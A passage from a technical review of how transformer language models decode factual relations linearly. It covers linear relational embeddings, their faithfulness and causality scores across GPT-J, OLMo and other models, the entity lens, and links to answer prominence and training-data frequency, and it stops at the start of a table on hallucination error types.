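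Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same structure in language models, which were not trained to have it. Let $s$ be the subject representation after some layer, $c$ the text that expresses the relation, and $F(s, c)$ the vector at the final token after the last layer. They proposed that, for some relations, $F$ is close to an affine map of $s$ (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE).

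Instead of training the map, they calculated it from the model's own slopes. Take one subject $s_0$, such as Miles Davis in "Miles Davis plays the". The Jacobian $J_0$ is a table of slopes at that point, and each entry gives the change in one number of the output when one number of the subject vector rises slightly. The first-order approximation of $F$ near $s_0$ is then

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J_0\,(s - s_0)$$

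One subject could be unrepresentative, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight examples of the relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad\qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i\, s_i\bigr]$$

Each example came at the end of a prompt that listed the other seven with their answers, which made the model more likely to state the fact.

The map $Ws + b$ has the problem that it changes too little from one subject to the next. Rearranging it shows why this matters:

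$$Ws + b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} F(s_i, c_i) + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first sum is the same for every subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that if the slopes are too shallow, this sum dominates and the map returns much the same answer for everyone. Hernandez and colleagues found that the slopes are too shallow. On four relations, the real change in $F$ between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as $W$ predicted. This may be partly because transformers rescale vectors to a standard length at several points, so a slope can have the right direction but the wrong size.

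They therefore multiplied the matrix by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Here $\beta W s$ is the subject term and $b$ is the anchor. Each model has one value of $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. Increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 2.25 raised the map's average agreement with GPT-J's answers from 43% to 59%. At $\beta = 0$ the map ignores the subject, but it still agreed 17% of the time because some relations have one very common answer.

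### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues judge an LRE by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same token first. With $D$ for the step that turns an output vector into token scores, an LRE is faithful on a subject if

$$\underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; D\bigl(\text{LRE}(s)\bigr)_t = \underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; D\bigl(F(s, c)\bigr)_t$$

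The true answer does not appear in this formula.

Causality tests whether the model uses the direction that the LRE has found. Let $o = F(s, c)$ be the output vector for one subject and $o'$ the output vector for another subject with a different answer. Running the LRE backwards gives the change to the first subject's vector that should produce the second subject's answer:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

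The edit succeeds if the model, given $s + \Delta s$ in place of $s$, ranks the second answer highest. $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudoinverse, which reverses $W$ only along the directions where $W$ acts most strongly. A full inverse would let noise from the weak directions dominate the edit. In GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the best rank was between 17 and 243, depending on the relation.

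A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates both measures. Suppose the first entry of a subject vector represents sport (positive for basketball, negative for tennis) and the second represents nationality. Michael Jordan is $(2, 1)$ and Roger Federer is $(-2, -1)$. On the prompt about sport, the model gives basketball the score $g(x)$ and tennis the score $-g(x)$, where $x$ is the first entry. The function $g$ is continuous, with $g(0) = 0$, slope 2 between $-1$ and $1$, and slope 0.5 elsewhere. So $g(2) = 2.5$ and $g(-2) = -2.5$, and the model answers correctly for both men.

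1. At Jordan's vector the slope is 0.5, and nationality has no effect, so
$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$
2. The anchor is Jordan's output minus $Ws$, which is $(2.5, -2.5) - (1, -1) = (1.5, -1.5)$.
3. For Federer, $Ws = (-1, 1)$. With $\beta = 1$ the LRE gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which means basketball. The model answers tennis, so the LRE is unfaithful here.
4. With $\beta = 2.25$ the subject term becomes $(-2.25, 2.25)$ and the LRE gives $(-0.75, 0.75)$, which means tennis.

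The factor helps because the slope at Jordan is 0.5, while the average slope between the two men is 1.25.

To make the model answer "tennis" for Jordan, we need $o' - o = (-2.5, 2.5) - (2.5, -2.5) = (-5, 5)$. Multiplying this by the pseudoinverse of $W$ gives $\Delta s = (-10, 0)$, so Jordan's vector becomes $(-8, 1)$. Now $g(-8) = -5.5$, and the model answers tennis. The edit is larger than necessary, since a change of $-4$ would have been enough. Dividing the edit by $\beta$ would bring it closer to $-4$, but Hernandez and colleagues found that edits to real models work better at the larger size. The nationality entry stays at 1 because $Ws$ does not depend on it.

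### Results on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues assembled about 11,000 examples of 47 relations, 26 of which are factual, such as a person's mother or a company's headquarters. The rest concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (past tenses) and social bias (the gender associated with an occupation). They kept only the examples that the model completed correctly, which for GPT-J was about half. For each relation they searched for the best layer and rank, and averaged the results over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

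Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. This selection shows the range:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparative form of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| person's native language | 30 | 65% | 87% |
| person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
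| person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| country a landmark is in | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Linear decoding fails most clearly on the CEO relation. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness, at any layer or with any choice of examples, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. (Their table of counts gives about 90 of 298, averaged over the trials.) They conclude that the model retrieves these names through a more complicated, non-linear process.

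None of the 47 relations covers the city where a particular person was born or worked. One called "name birthplace" scores 92%, but it belongs to the bias category and has only eight possible answers.

Faithfulness also depends on the layer from which the LRE reads the subject. For an athlete's sport, the LRE works from layers 7 to 17, after which faithfulness drops steeply. If the prompt leaves out the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport follows the name directly, faithfulness keeps improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, at the name, the late layers stop holding attributes and start preparing the next word.

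### Simpler maps, and edits to the subject

The low scores could come from how the map is estimated, so Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives: the logit lens applied directly to the subject representation, a constant vector added to that representation, a linear regression trained on eight examples, and an LRE that starts from the subject's plain embedding rather than its enriched vector. All four were less faithful than the original LRE in every category of relation. The lower faithfulness of the embedding version fits the evidence that the early layers add most of a subject's attributes.

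Eight pairs of vectors are too few for regression to determine a matrix with over 16 million entries, while a Jacobian gives slopes in every direction from each example. The regression's worse performance is therefore little evidence of how it would do with more data. The constant vector also matters less for some relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix alone does nearly as well as the full map on word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

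The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average (causality), while the decoders' predictions matched the model's 59% of the time (faithfulness). After an edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", and "Siri was created by" with "Google". For selected relations, the edits did about as well at each layer as replacing the subject's vector with the other subject's vector, which is the most one could expect. Inserting the target answer's vector directly did worse, so the edit does more than write the answer at the subject's position.

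Across relations, faithfulness and causality correlate at 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues choose the layer and rank to maximise causality, and at 0.74 when they maximise faithfulness instead. To look for side effects, they read some of the generated text and found it fluent. That check would not show whether the model still gives the right birthplace for Miles Davis after the edit.

### A newer model

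Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B (2025) for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The LRE agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, 7.5% for a person's father, 7% for mothers and 5% for CEOs. The range is as wide as in GPT-J, and the same relations have the lowest agreement.

Several relations in the middle scored much higher than in GPT-J. The country of a landmark scored 80%, compared with 36% in GPT-J, and a company's headquarters scored 54%, compared with 21%. The two studies also differ in method. Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each relation, using the same subjects they then scored, which inflates the scores. The data also include only 24 countries, so 87.5% corresponds to 21 of them. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) had found a similar ordering of relations in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, whose scores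 correlated with GPT-J's at 0.85 and 0.71.

### An unfaithful decoder is not a wrong answer

A faithfulness of 7% for fathers does not mean that the model gets 93% of fathers wrong. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, GPT-J had named every one of those fathers correctly. The linear approximation failed to reproduce the answers. Suppose we had an LRE for birthplaces and applied it to Obama:

| Model's answer | LRE's answer | Is the LRE faithful here? | Is the model right? |
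|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | Honolulu | yes | yes |
| Honolulu | Chicago | no | yes |
| Chicago | Chicago | yes | no |
| Chicago | Honolulu | no | no |

Hernandez and colleagues kept only correct answers, so their faithfulness scores cover only the first two rows. They built a separate probing tool, the attribute lens, around the possibility in the last row. Rohweder and colleagues scored each LRE against the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, so their figures mix all four rows.

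A second experiment by Rohweder and colleagues found both kinds of failure. It began with 31 countries whose capital is not their largest city. For nine of them, OLMo-3-7B gave the same city as both the capital and the largest city, so the model itself produced a related-but-wrong answer. For example, it gave the capital of the Philippines as the largest city. For the other 22 countries, the model got both right, but the LRE reproduced only 12 of the capitals. Sometimes the LRE gave a well-known city instead, such as Geneva for Switzerland, which has the form of a related-but-wrong answer even though the model had answered correctly.

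In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues fitted LREs for 25 factual relations in two OLMo models (2024) and GPT-J. Examples that the model answered incorrectly worked as well for fitting as those it answered correctly. This suggests that the slopes are similar in both cases, so a wrong answer need not involve a different kind of computation. The evidence is weak, because an average over eight examples could hide differences between them.

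Low faithfulness doesn't prove that the relation has no linear structure either. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude. They trained linear probes to match the model's probabilities over a few options, such as past, present and future for the tense of a sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B (both 2024), these probes found linear structure that an adapted LRE missed. But they tested properties of whole sentences with very few possible answers, unlike the relation between a company and its CEO.

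*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* studies a case closer to factual recall. With many more examples per relation, a trained linear map could predict the answer's output vector from the subject's vector, a linear structure that Hernandez and colleagues had reported as absent. The researchers scored each map by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for relations about people and 0.58 for relations about companies. This shows that the attribute is present in linear form, but not that the model reads it that way, because the researchers trained the map separately from the model, whereas an LRE is computed from the model's own slopes.

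### How scoring can inflate faithfulness

Both measures compare only the first token of the answer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which count as the same answer because they share a first token. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, 26 relations have no answers that share a first token under any of the tokenizers, but only 54% of the universities have a unique first token in GPT-J.

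OLMo-3-7B's answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so an LRE that always outputs "University" would match it on all 54. This is a serious problem for studying related-but-wrong answers. If a model gave "University of Oxford" instead of "University of Cambridge" for Stephen Hawking's professorship, the first token would be the same.

Numbers caused a more extreme error. The OLMo tokenizer separates the space before a year from its digits, so the LREs for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100% by predicting a space. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. The LLaMA-13B tokenizer splits years into single digits, and nearly all of the years start with 1. Hernandez and colleagues left those relations out for that model.

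Faithfulness scores can also be high because one answer is common. The LRE for the continent of a landmark reached 92% on OLMo-3-7B, but Merullo and colleagues dropped that relation from their analysis because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. They generally prefer to measure causality, because an LRE can easily match a model that often predicts the same token.

These problems don't overturn the overall ranking of relations. Shared first tokens can only raise the LRE's faithfulness score for the father relation, which ranks near the bottom anyway. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured linearity without first tokens, by comparing the direction of the predicted vector with the direction of the answer's vector. Across 28 relations, the correlation between this measure and faithfulness was 0.86 to 0.90 in each of four models with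 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### What a faithful decoder shows about extraction

Hernandez and colleagues also applied their LREs to subject vectors from prompts containing only the subject's name and got similar results. So for the relations that an LRE captures, the attribute can be read linearly from the subject representation before the model has seen any relation, which agrees with the argument from the attention mask.

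Because $F$ includes every route from the subject to the output, through subject heads, mixed heads, MLPs and the words in between, the LRE doesn't identify which parts of the model extract the attribute. Subject heads that always write the same attributes would look nearly linear from $F$'s inputs and outputs alone. So would a head whose attention the relation has increased, as long as that attention varies little between subjects.

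Comparing the matrix $W$ across relations is one way to tell these accounts apart. If subject and relation signals add, a different relation should change the anchor and leave $W$ roughly the same, whereas $W$ should change if the relation selects among the subject's attributes. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts between LREs for the same subjects. For the 22 countries, they combined the anchor for capitals with the subject term for largest cities. This gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact LRE. Combining the anchor for largest cities with the subject term for capitals gave the correct largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the intact LRE. The anchor alone gave no correct answers.

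For these countries, the anchor therefore contains most of what distinguishes "capital" from "largest city", as the additive account predicts. A sum can solve this case because an anchor that raises capitals in general will favour Canberra over Sydney, but it can't separate a person's birthplace from their workplace in the same way.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders on the true answers, mainly in GPT-J, and applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Many decoders worked well outside their own relation. For example, the decoder for the gender associated with an occupation did better on personal characteristics than the decoder trained for characteristics. The researchers conclude that these decoders extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather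 than represent individual relations.

The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit did about equally well on each other's relation, at around 30%, so they barely told the two relations apart. This is a small version of the birthplace problem, because green can be the answer to either question. The evidence is limited because there are only about 30 fruits for each relation, and some are the same colour inside and out. A decoder of this kind can be accurate on a relation but unable to distinguish it from a similar one.

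## Why some relations can be decoded linearly and others cannot

In OLMo-3-7B, as in GPT-J, LREs reproduce most answers about capitals and hardly any about fathers. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the subject, rather than to some relations being simpler functions than others. They argue that a linear map can read out an answer if that answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, whatever the prompt goes on to ask.

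The difference matters for related-but-wrong answers because a map that reads out the most prominent city in Obama's vector would return the same city for his birthplace and his workplace.

### A readout that does not use the relation

To test their account, Rohweder and colleagues built a tool called the entity lens. It estimates what the model would say about a subject after the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the subject's name replaces the braces. The lens is an LRE with the relation taken out. An LRE adds a sum that is the same for every subject to one that depends on how the subject differs from the reference subjects $s_i$. Rohweder and colleagues drop the first sum. The factor $\beta$, which scales the second, then has no effect, because it only stretches the whole output vector, and the model normalises that vector before scoring the tokens. With $n$ reference subjects, what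 remains is the contrastive entity lens for an entity $e$:

$$\text{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

The Jacobians $J_i$ now come from the neutral prompt, and the reference subjects are of the same type as $e$, such as other countries for a country. Subtracting $s_i$ removes whatever the subject shares with the references. For Russia, the researchers wanted words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" and not "Europe", which fits Spain just as well. A second version, the noncontrastive lens, skips the subtraction:

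$$\text{NEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\, s_e$$

The subtraction can remove the answer. For 61 French speakers, the contrastive lens ranked the word "French" 47th when the eight references were not French speakers and 665th when all eight were. The noncontrastive lens ranked it 64th and 55th in the same two conditions. For 23 people who were not French speakers, the contrastive lens did best with the French-speaking references. The researchers prefer the noncontrastive lens because no reference set is neutral for every relation, but their main result uses the contrastive one.

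To score a relation, they gave the model eight worked examples followed by a subject, and recorded its top answer $m_e$. They then looked up where the lens ranks that token among all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$A_r = -\,\underset{e}{\text{median}}\; \log_{10} \text{rank}_e(m_e)$$

The relation thus decides which token they look up but plays no part in computing the lens. They used layer 17, about halfway through the network, for every relation. Here are some of the results, with $A_r$ converted back into a rank:

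| Relation | Median rank of the model's answer under the lens | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| country's largest city | 6 | 92% |
| country's capital | 7 | 88% |
| athlete's sport | 17 | 95% |
| country a landmark is in | 49 | 80% |
| person's occupation | 550 | 71% |
| person's father | 5,100 | 7% |
| person's mother | 15,000 | 7% |
| company's headquarters | 17,000 | 54% |
| country's currency | 31,000 | 40% |
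| company's CEO | 32,000 | 5% |

Over 28 relations, the lens score and faithfulness have a rank correlation of 0.7355, where 1 would mean that both rank the relations in the same order. Several controls barely changed this figure. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave values between 0.696 and 0.799, so the result does not depend on the eleven relations about people. The correlation was 0.757 after adjusting for how many subjects share each answer, 0.755 after adjusting for how readily the model produces the answer's first token after generic text, and 0.784 after adjusting for both.

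With only 28 relations, though, a few can change the correlation considerably. It would have been 0.416 without the correction to the two relations about presidents' years. The faithfulness figures are also optimistic, since the researchers tuned the LREs on the same subjects they used for scoring.

They stress that the result is a correlation and doesn't show that an LRE uses what the lens reads. Part of the agreement could arise because both tools rely on averaged Jacobians. A relation could do badly on both because Jacobians describe its subjects poorly, rather than because the answer lacks prominence.

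The lens also predicts the LRE's success much less well within a relation than between relations. If prominence determines whether a linear map works, the LRE should get the sport right for the people whose sport ranks high under the lens. Within single relations, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.401 to 0.664, with a median of 0.235. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to flaws in the data, such as subjects who share a name with someone better known, but they have not yet shown that cleaner data would raise them.

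In a separate check that doesn't depend on Jacobians, the researchers had the model write 90 tokens after "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," for 14 relations, and checked whether the true answer appeared. They call the success rate the answer's prominence. It was 96% for the country a city is in, 69% for an athlete's sport, 11% for a person's father and 10% for the mother. Prominence correlated at 0.570 with how often the lens put the true answer in its top five.

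The values in their tables also give a rank correlation of about 0.7 between prominence and LRE faithfulness over the same 14 relations. This is better evidence for the account than the lens result, because generating ordinary text and using an LRE are methods with little in common. The biggest exception is the relation between a country and its largest city. The city appeared in the generated text for only 21% of countries, but the relation has a faithfulness of 92%.

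### The same comparison in other models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the analysis on six more models and compared the lenses with simpler readouts. The numbers are rank correlations with LRE faithfulness.

| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
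| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |

The main result comes from the model with the highest correlation. In GPT-J, on which Hernandez and colleagues based most of their work, the entity lens predicts faithfulness much less well. The plain logit lens predicts it better than either entity lens in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, and about as well in Mistral. These results weaken the case for the entity lens as the right measure of prominence. They don't undermine the idea that prominence matters, because the logit lens also reads out the subject's vector without using the relation, and it uses no Jacobian.

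The correlation depended heavily on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, "{} is known for" at first gave a correlation of only 0.34. The subject's vectors were abnormally large when the name stood at the start of the input, so the researchers put a line break before it, and the correlation rose to 0.66. Other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers tried them because the first result was low, so the Qwen figure partly reflects that search.

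The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used as evidence of enrichment, does not predict faithfulness in any of these models, and in two of them the correlation is clearly negative. This is plausible because a vector could encode many words associated with the subject without encoding the particular answer that a relation needs.

Valer and colleagues found that the same relation can be linear in one model and not in another, which is another reason to doubt that linearity is a property of the relation itself. They trained a probe on the model's vector for a sentence with no question attached, to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when the probe matches the model on every sentence. For identifying a sentence's language, the probe scored 0.98 on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 on the middle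 layer of Gemma-2-2B. Gemma was also much worse at the task, which the researchers attribute to its mostly English training text and smaller size.

Rewording the question had little effect in Llama. When the researchers asked whether a sentence was true and changed the permitted answers from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or to "Yes" and "No", the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.94. Gemma's scores varied more, mainly in the early layers.

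Valer and colleagues also found linear structure in wrong answers. Llama did slightly worse at telling facts from opinions than a rule that always gives the more common answer, but the probe still reproduced Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. So a linear map can be faithful to a model even when the model does the task poorly.

### How many answers there are

The number of possible answers affects faithfulness in a way that prominence doesn't capture. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict faithfulness from the lens score, then looked at the relations furthest from that line.

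| Relation | Faithfulness | Predicted from the lens score |
|---|---|---|
| gender associated with a name | 53% | 24% |
| person's university | 59% | 33% |
| continent a landmark is on | 92% | 68% |
| company's CEO | 5% | 31% |
| person's mother | 7% | 37% |
| person's father | 7% | 45% |

For the first three, the LRE has only a handful of possible answers, so it can match the model without extracting much information from the subject. For example, people aren't known mainly for the gender of their name, but that relation has only two possible answers.

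Two of the three scores are no better than a constant answer would achieve, so they give no evidence that the map uses any information about the subject. The gender relation has 19 names, so if the model always gives one of two answers, repeating the more common one would match it for at least 10 names, or 53%. For the other relation, an LRE that always answered "University" would score 59%, the same as the actual LRE. Only the continent relation's LRE scores well above the share of the most common answer.

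At the other end are relations with hundreds of possible answers, where nearly every subject has its own. An LRE has to rank one name above all the others using slopes averaged over eight people, so small errors in the slopes are more likely to put the wrong name first. Rohweder and colleagues say only that the task is so hard that the details of the subject's vector no longer matter.

Their measure of this factor, the average number of subjects per answer, ranges from 1 to 189. On its own it correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.355), partly because it doesn't distinguish relations with few possible answers from those with many. Capitals and fathers both have one subject per answer, but the data contains only 24 capitals and more than 900 fathers. The size of the answer set would probably separate such relations better.

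### How often the subject and answer occur together

Merullo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, which is public for all three of their models. They counted how often a relation's subjects and answers occur together in the text. Across relations, this count correlated at 0.82 with causality, the rate at which edits based on the LRE change the model's answer as intended.

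They also found that a relation consistently had a linear representation once its subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The timing of those occurrences during training made no difference. These thresholds have exceptions, including the relation between a star and its constellation, and three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size.

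The result applies to causality, so it doesn't directly explain why faithfulness varies. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether document counts in the training data could explain it for OLMo-3-7B. Of their simple counts, the number of documents that mention the answer correlated best with faithfulness, at 0.57. The correlation was 0.46 for documents that mention both subject and answer, and 0.14 for documents that mention the subject. All three are lower than the entity lens's correlation in the same model. The counts are crude, because a document counted if the two names appeared anywhere in it, and alternative names were not matched.

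The figure for answers seems to conflict with one of their controls, in which faithfulness had no relation to the model's general tendency to produce an answer's first token (−0.11). But the two measures differ a lot. Many documents may mention Switzerland without making "Switzerland" a likely word after a generic opening.

The frequency and prominence explanations may be compatible. If a name and a city appear together in thousands of documents, many training updates could encode the city in the name's vector, and the lens would then rank it highly. The LRE results for countries are consistent with this. For the nine countries from the standard dataset whose capital is not their largest city, the LREs got seven capitals and seven largest cities right. For 13 added countries, which are rarer in text, they got five of each. Some wrong answers were the country's own name, as for Kazakhstan,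 or a famous city linked to the country, such as Paris for Morocco.

Co-occurrence counts don't distinguish between relations. Every document that mentions both Obama and Chicago adds to the same count, whether it is about his work, his house or a speech. If this count is what makes an answer easy to read out, the reason can have nothing to do with the question.

### Exchanging the parts of two decoders

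When Rohweder and colleagues swapped anchors and subject terms between the LREs for capitals and largest cities, the anchor mostly determined which of the two relations was decoded. They also tried two other pairings for countries and repeated the experiment on 24 athletes, asking for each one's position and sport. The entries are the number of correct answers.

| Answer sought by the anchor | Subjects | Own subject term | Term from the paired relation | Noncontrastive entity lens | Term for the country's currency | No subject term | Lens output for another subject |
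|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 7 | 6 |
| athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 6 | 3 |

The last column shows that the subject term must come from the right subject. It need not come from the right relation, and for athletes it need not come from a relation at all. Pairing the sport anchor with the lens output, computed from "{} is known for", gives the sport almost as often as the real LRE does. The swap may be easier than it looks for positions, because an athlete's sport leaves only a few plausible ones.

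For countries, the subject term depends partly on the relation. The term for largest cities preserved 11 of the 12 capitals that the intact LRE got right, while the currency term preserved 6 and the lens 7. Capitals and largest cities are both cities, so their subject terms probably carry similar information about a country's cities, which the currency term and the lens carry less strongly.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not choose $\beta = 3$ fully blind, since they had looked at an earlier version of the experiment on the same athletes and some of the same countries. But the main comparison doesn't depend on the anchor. Over 500 anchors fitted to other reference subjects, the intact LRE got 10.7 capitals right on average, and the version with the largest-city term got 9.7. The entity lens was less stable, getting between 1 and 8 capitals and between 7 and 20 positions right.

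Rohweder and colleagues say the strongest test would compare a person's father and mother, because the two relations share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer. They could not run it because the LREs for both relations almost never give the right name. Even this pair might be easier to tell apart than birthplace and workplace. Most first names show gender, so an anchor that raises men's names in general would help pick the father, whereas a city's name does not show that someone was born there.

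### Decoders applied to other relations

Christ and colleagues found further support for their claim that linear decoders extract broad properties when they extended the dataset from 47 to 79 relations. Decoders for relations with a shared property worked on one another's subjects, while decoders from unrelated groups scored zero. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues also found that a collection of decoders can be compressed heavily. Storing 47 separate decoder matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. They trained a single structure to generate all 47, and with fewer than one million numbers it matched the true answers better than decoders compressed one at a time. When they held some relations out of training, the structure produced good decoders only for those so similar to a training relation that the two decoders were practically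 interchangeable.

The claim goes further than the evidence. Most of the 47 decoders still worked best on their own relation, and the researchers describe the results as nearly diagonal, meaning few decoders transferred. They then built the larger dataset specifically to include overlapping relations. Some of the transfer is unrelated to meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter does well on superlatives, probably because "fastest" often begins with the same token as "fast". On subjects the compact structure had not seen, its decoders for the 79 relations averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

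Most of the successful transfers also differ from the case of related-but-wrong answers. The gender decoders are interchangeable because they all decode the same attribute, whether for occupations, personal characteristics or university degrees. A related-but-wrong answer involves two different attributes of the same subject. Among the relations that Christ and colleagues discuss, only the inside and outside colours of fruit clearly fit this case.

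Their arithmetic experiment has the right form, and its result goes against the general claim. They treated operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3" as relations between numbers. These relations share their subjects and answer type but need different answers. For 13, the first gives 19 and the second gives 10. A compact structure trained on three-quarters of the operations produced decoders for the rest that averaged 96% accuracy. Linear maps can therefore separate relations of the same type when each relation has its own matrix. However, numbers are unusually regular, and the researchers' decoders for ordinary facts did not generalise in this way.

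### Salient answers and relation-agnostic extraction

A head that always writes the most prominent attribute in the subject's vector will answer correctly when the prompt asks for that attribute. Sport is such an attribute for athletes. Pythia-2.8b has heads that write an athlete's sport whatever the prompt asks, and in OLMo-3-7B a neutral prompt supplies the sport nearly as well as the relation's own subject term does. For relations like this, high faithfulness is not evidence that the relation selects an attribute.

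However, the results don't show that the model extracts these answers independently of the relation. The entity lens differentiates through every layer above the subject's vector, including any head that responds to the words "is known for". A head whose attention depends on the relation can also look linear, so settling this would require experiments on single heads.

Relations with low prominence also limit how much a relation-agnostic account can explain. For the CEO relation, for example, no linear map came close to reproducing GPT-J's correct answers. This low faithfulness could mean that the answer was not prominent, that it was not linearly decodable, or that eight examples were too few to estimate the map. In any of these cases, GPT-J still found the name, so some part of recall must do more than read out the most prominent attribute.

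*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* bears on the last of these possibilities because it trained linear maps on many more examples. The maps covered 42 relations in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The relations were not limited to people and companies, and the mean reciprocal rank at the best layer was 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, it rose from 0.44 on the input to the first layer to 0.69 at a later layer. The best layer was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with gradual enrichment.

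The researchers had used Claude to compile these facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a benchmark of Wikipedia and Wikidata facts built without a language model. They kept only facts whose answer was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the trained maps ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

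So more attributes are linearly present in the subject's vector than eight-example LREs suggest, which supports the enrichment part of the relation-agnostic account. But the result is harder to interpret because some prompt templates put the relation before the name, as in "The century in which {} was born is the". In those prompts, the subject's vector can already depend on the relation, so the map might be decoding an answer that the model had begun to select.

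The same dataset contains relations that would test whether such maps separate answers of the same type, such as the director, producer and screenwriter of a film, or the years in which construction of a building started and ended. If, for films whose director and producer are different people, the map trained on directors often returned the director and the map trained on producers returned the producer, the vector would hold both names in separable form. Any confusion between them would then have to arise later, when the model reads the vector.

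## Whether real wrong answers come from extracting the wrong attribute

If a model names Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its vector for Obama may also have contained Honolulu, and the model made the error when it read the vector. Or the vector may never have contained Honolulu. Most experiments on attention heads and linear decoders can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers discarded the prompts their models got wrong. The few studies that compare wrong answers with correct ones suggest that the reading step often fails, but they rarely check whether the wrong answer was true of the subject.

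### Sorting errors by whether the right answer was available

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, collected about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways. ("Hallucination" is the field's term for a false statement by a model.) They kept only relations that give each subject a single answer. They tested Pythia-6.9b, GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. They took the highest-scoring capitalised token as the model's answer, which forces a choice even where the model might have continued with a lower-case word such as "a".

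They then applied the logit lens to each MLP update at the last token of the subject's name. If the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted enrichment as successful and called the mistake an extraction error. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment error. The right answer reached the top 1% for the great majority of correctly answered queries.

| | Llama-2 7B (chat) | Pythia-6.9b | GPT-J |
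|---|---|---|---|
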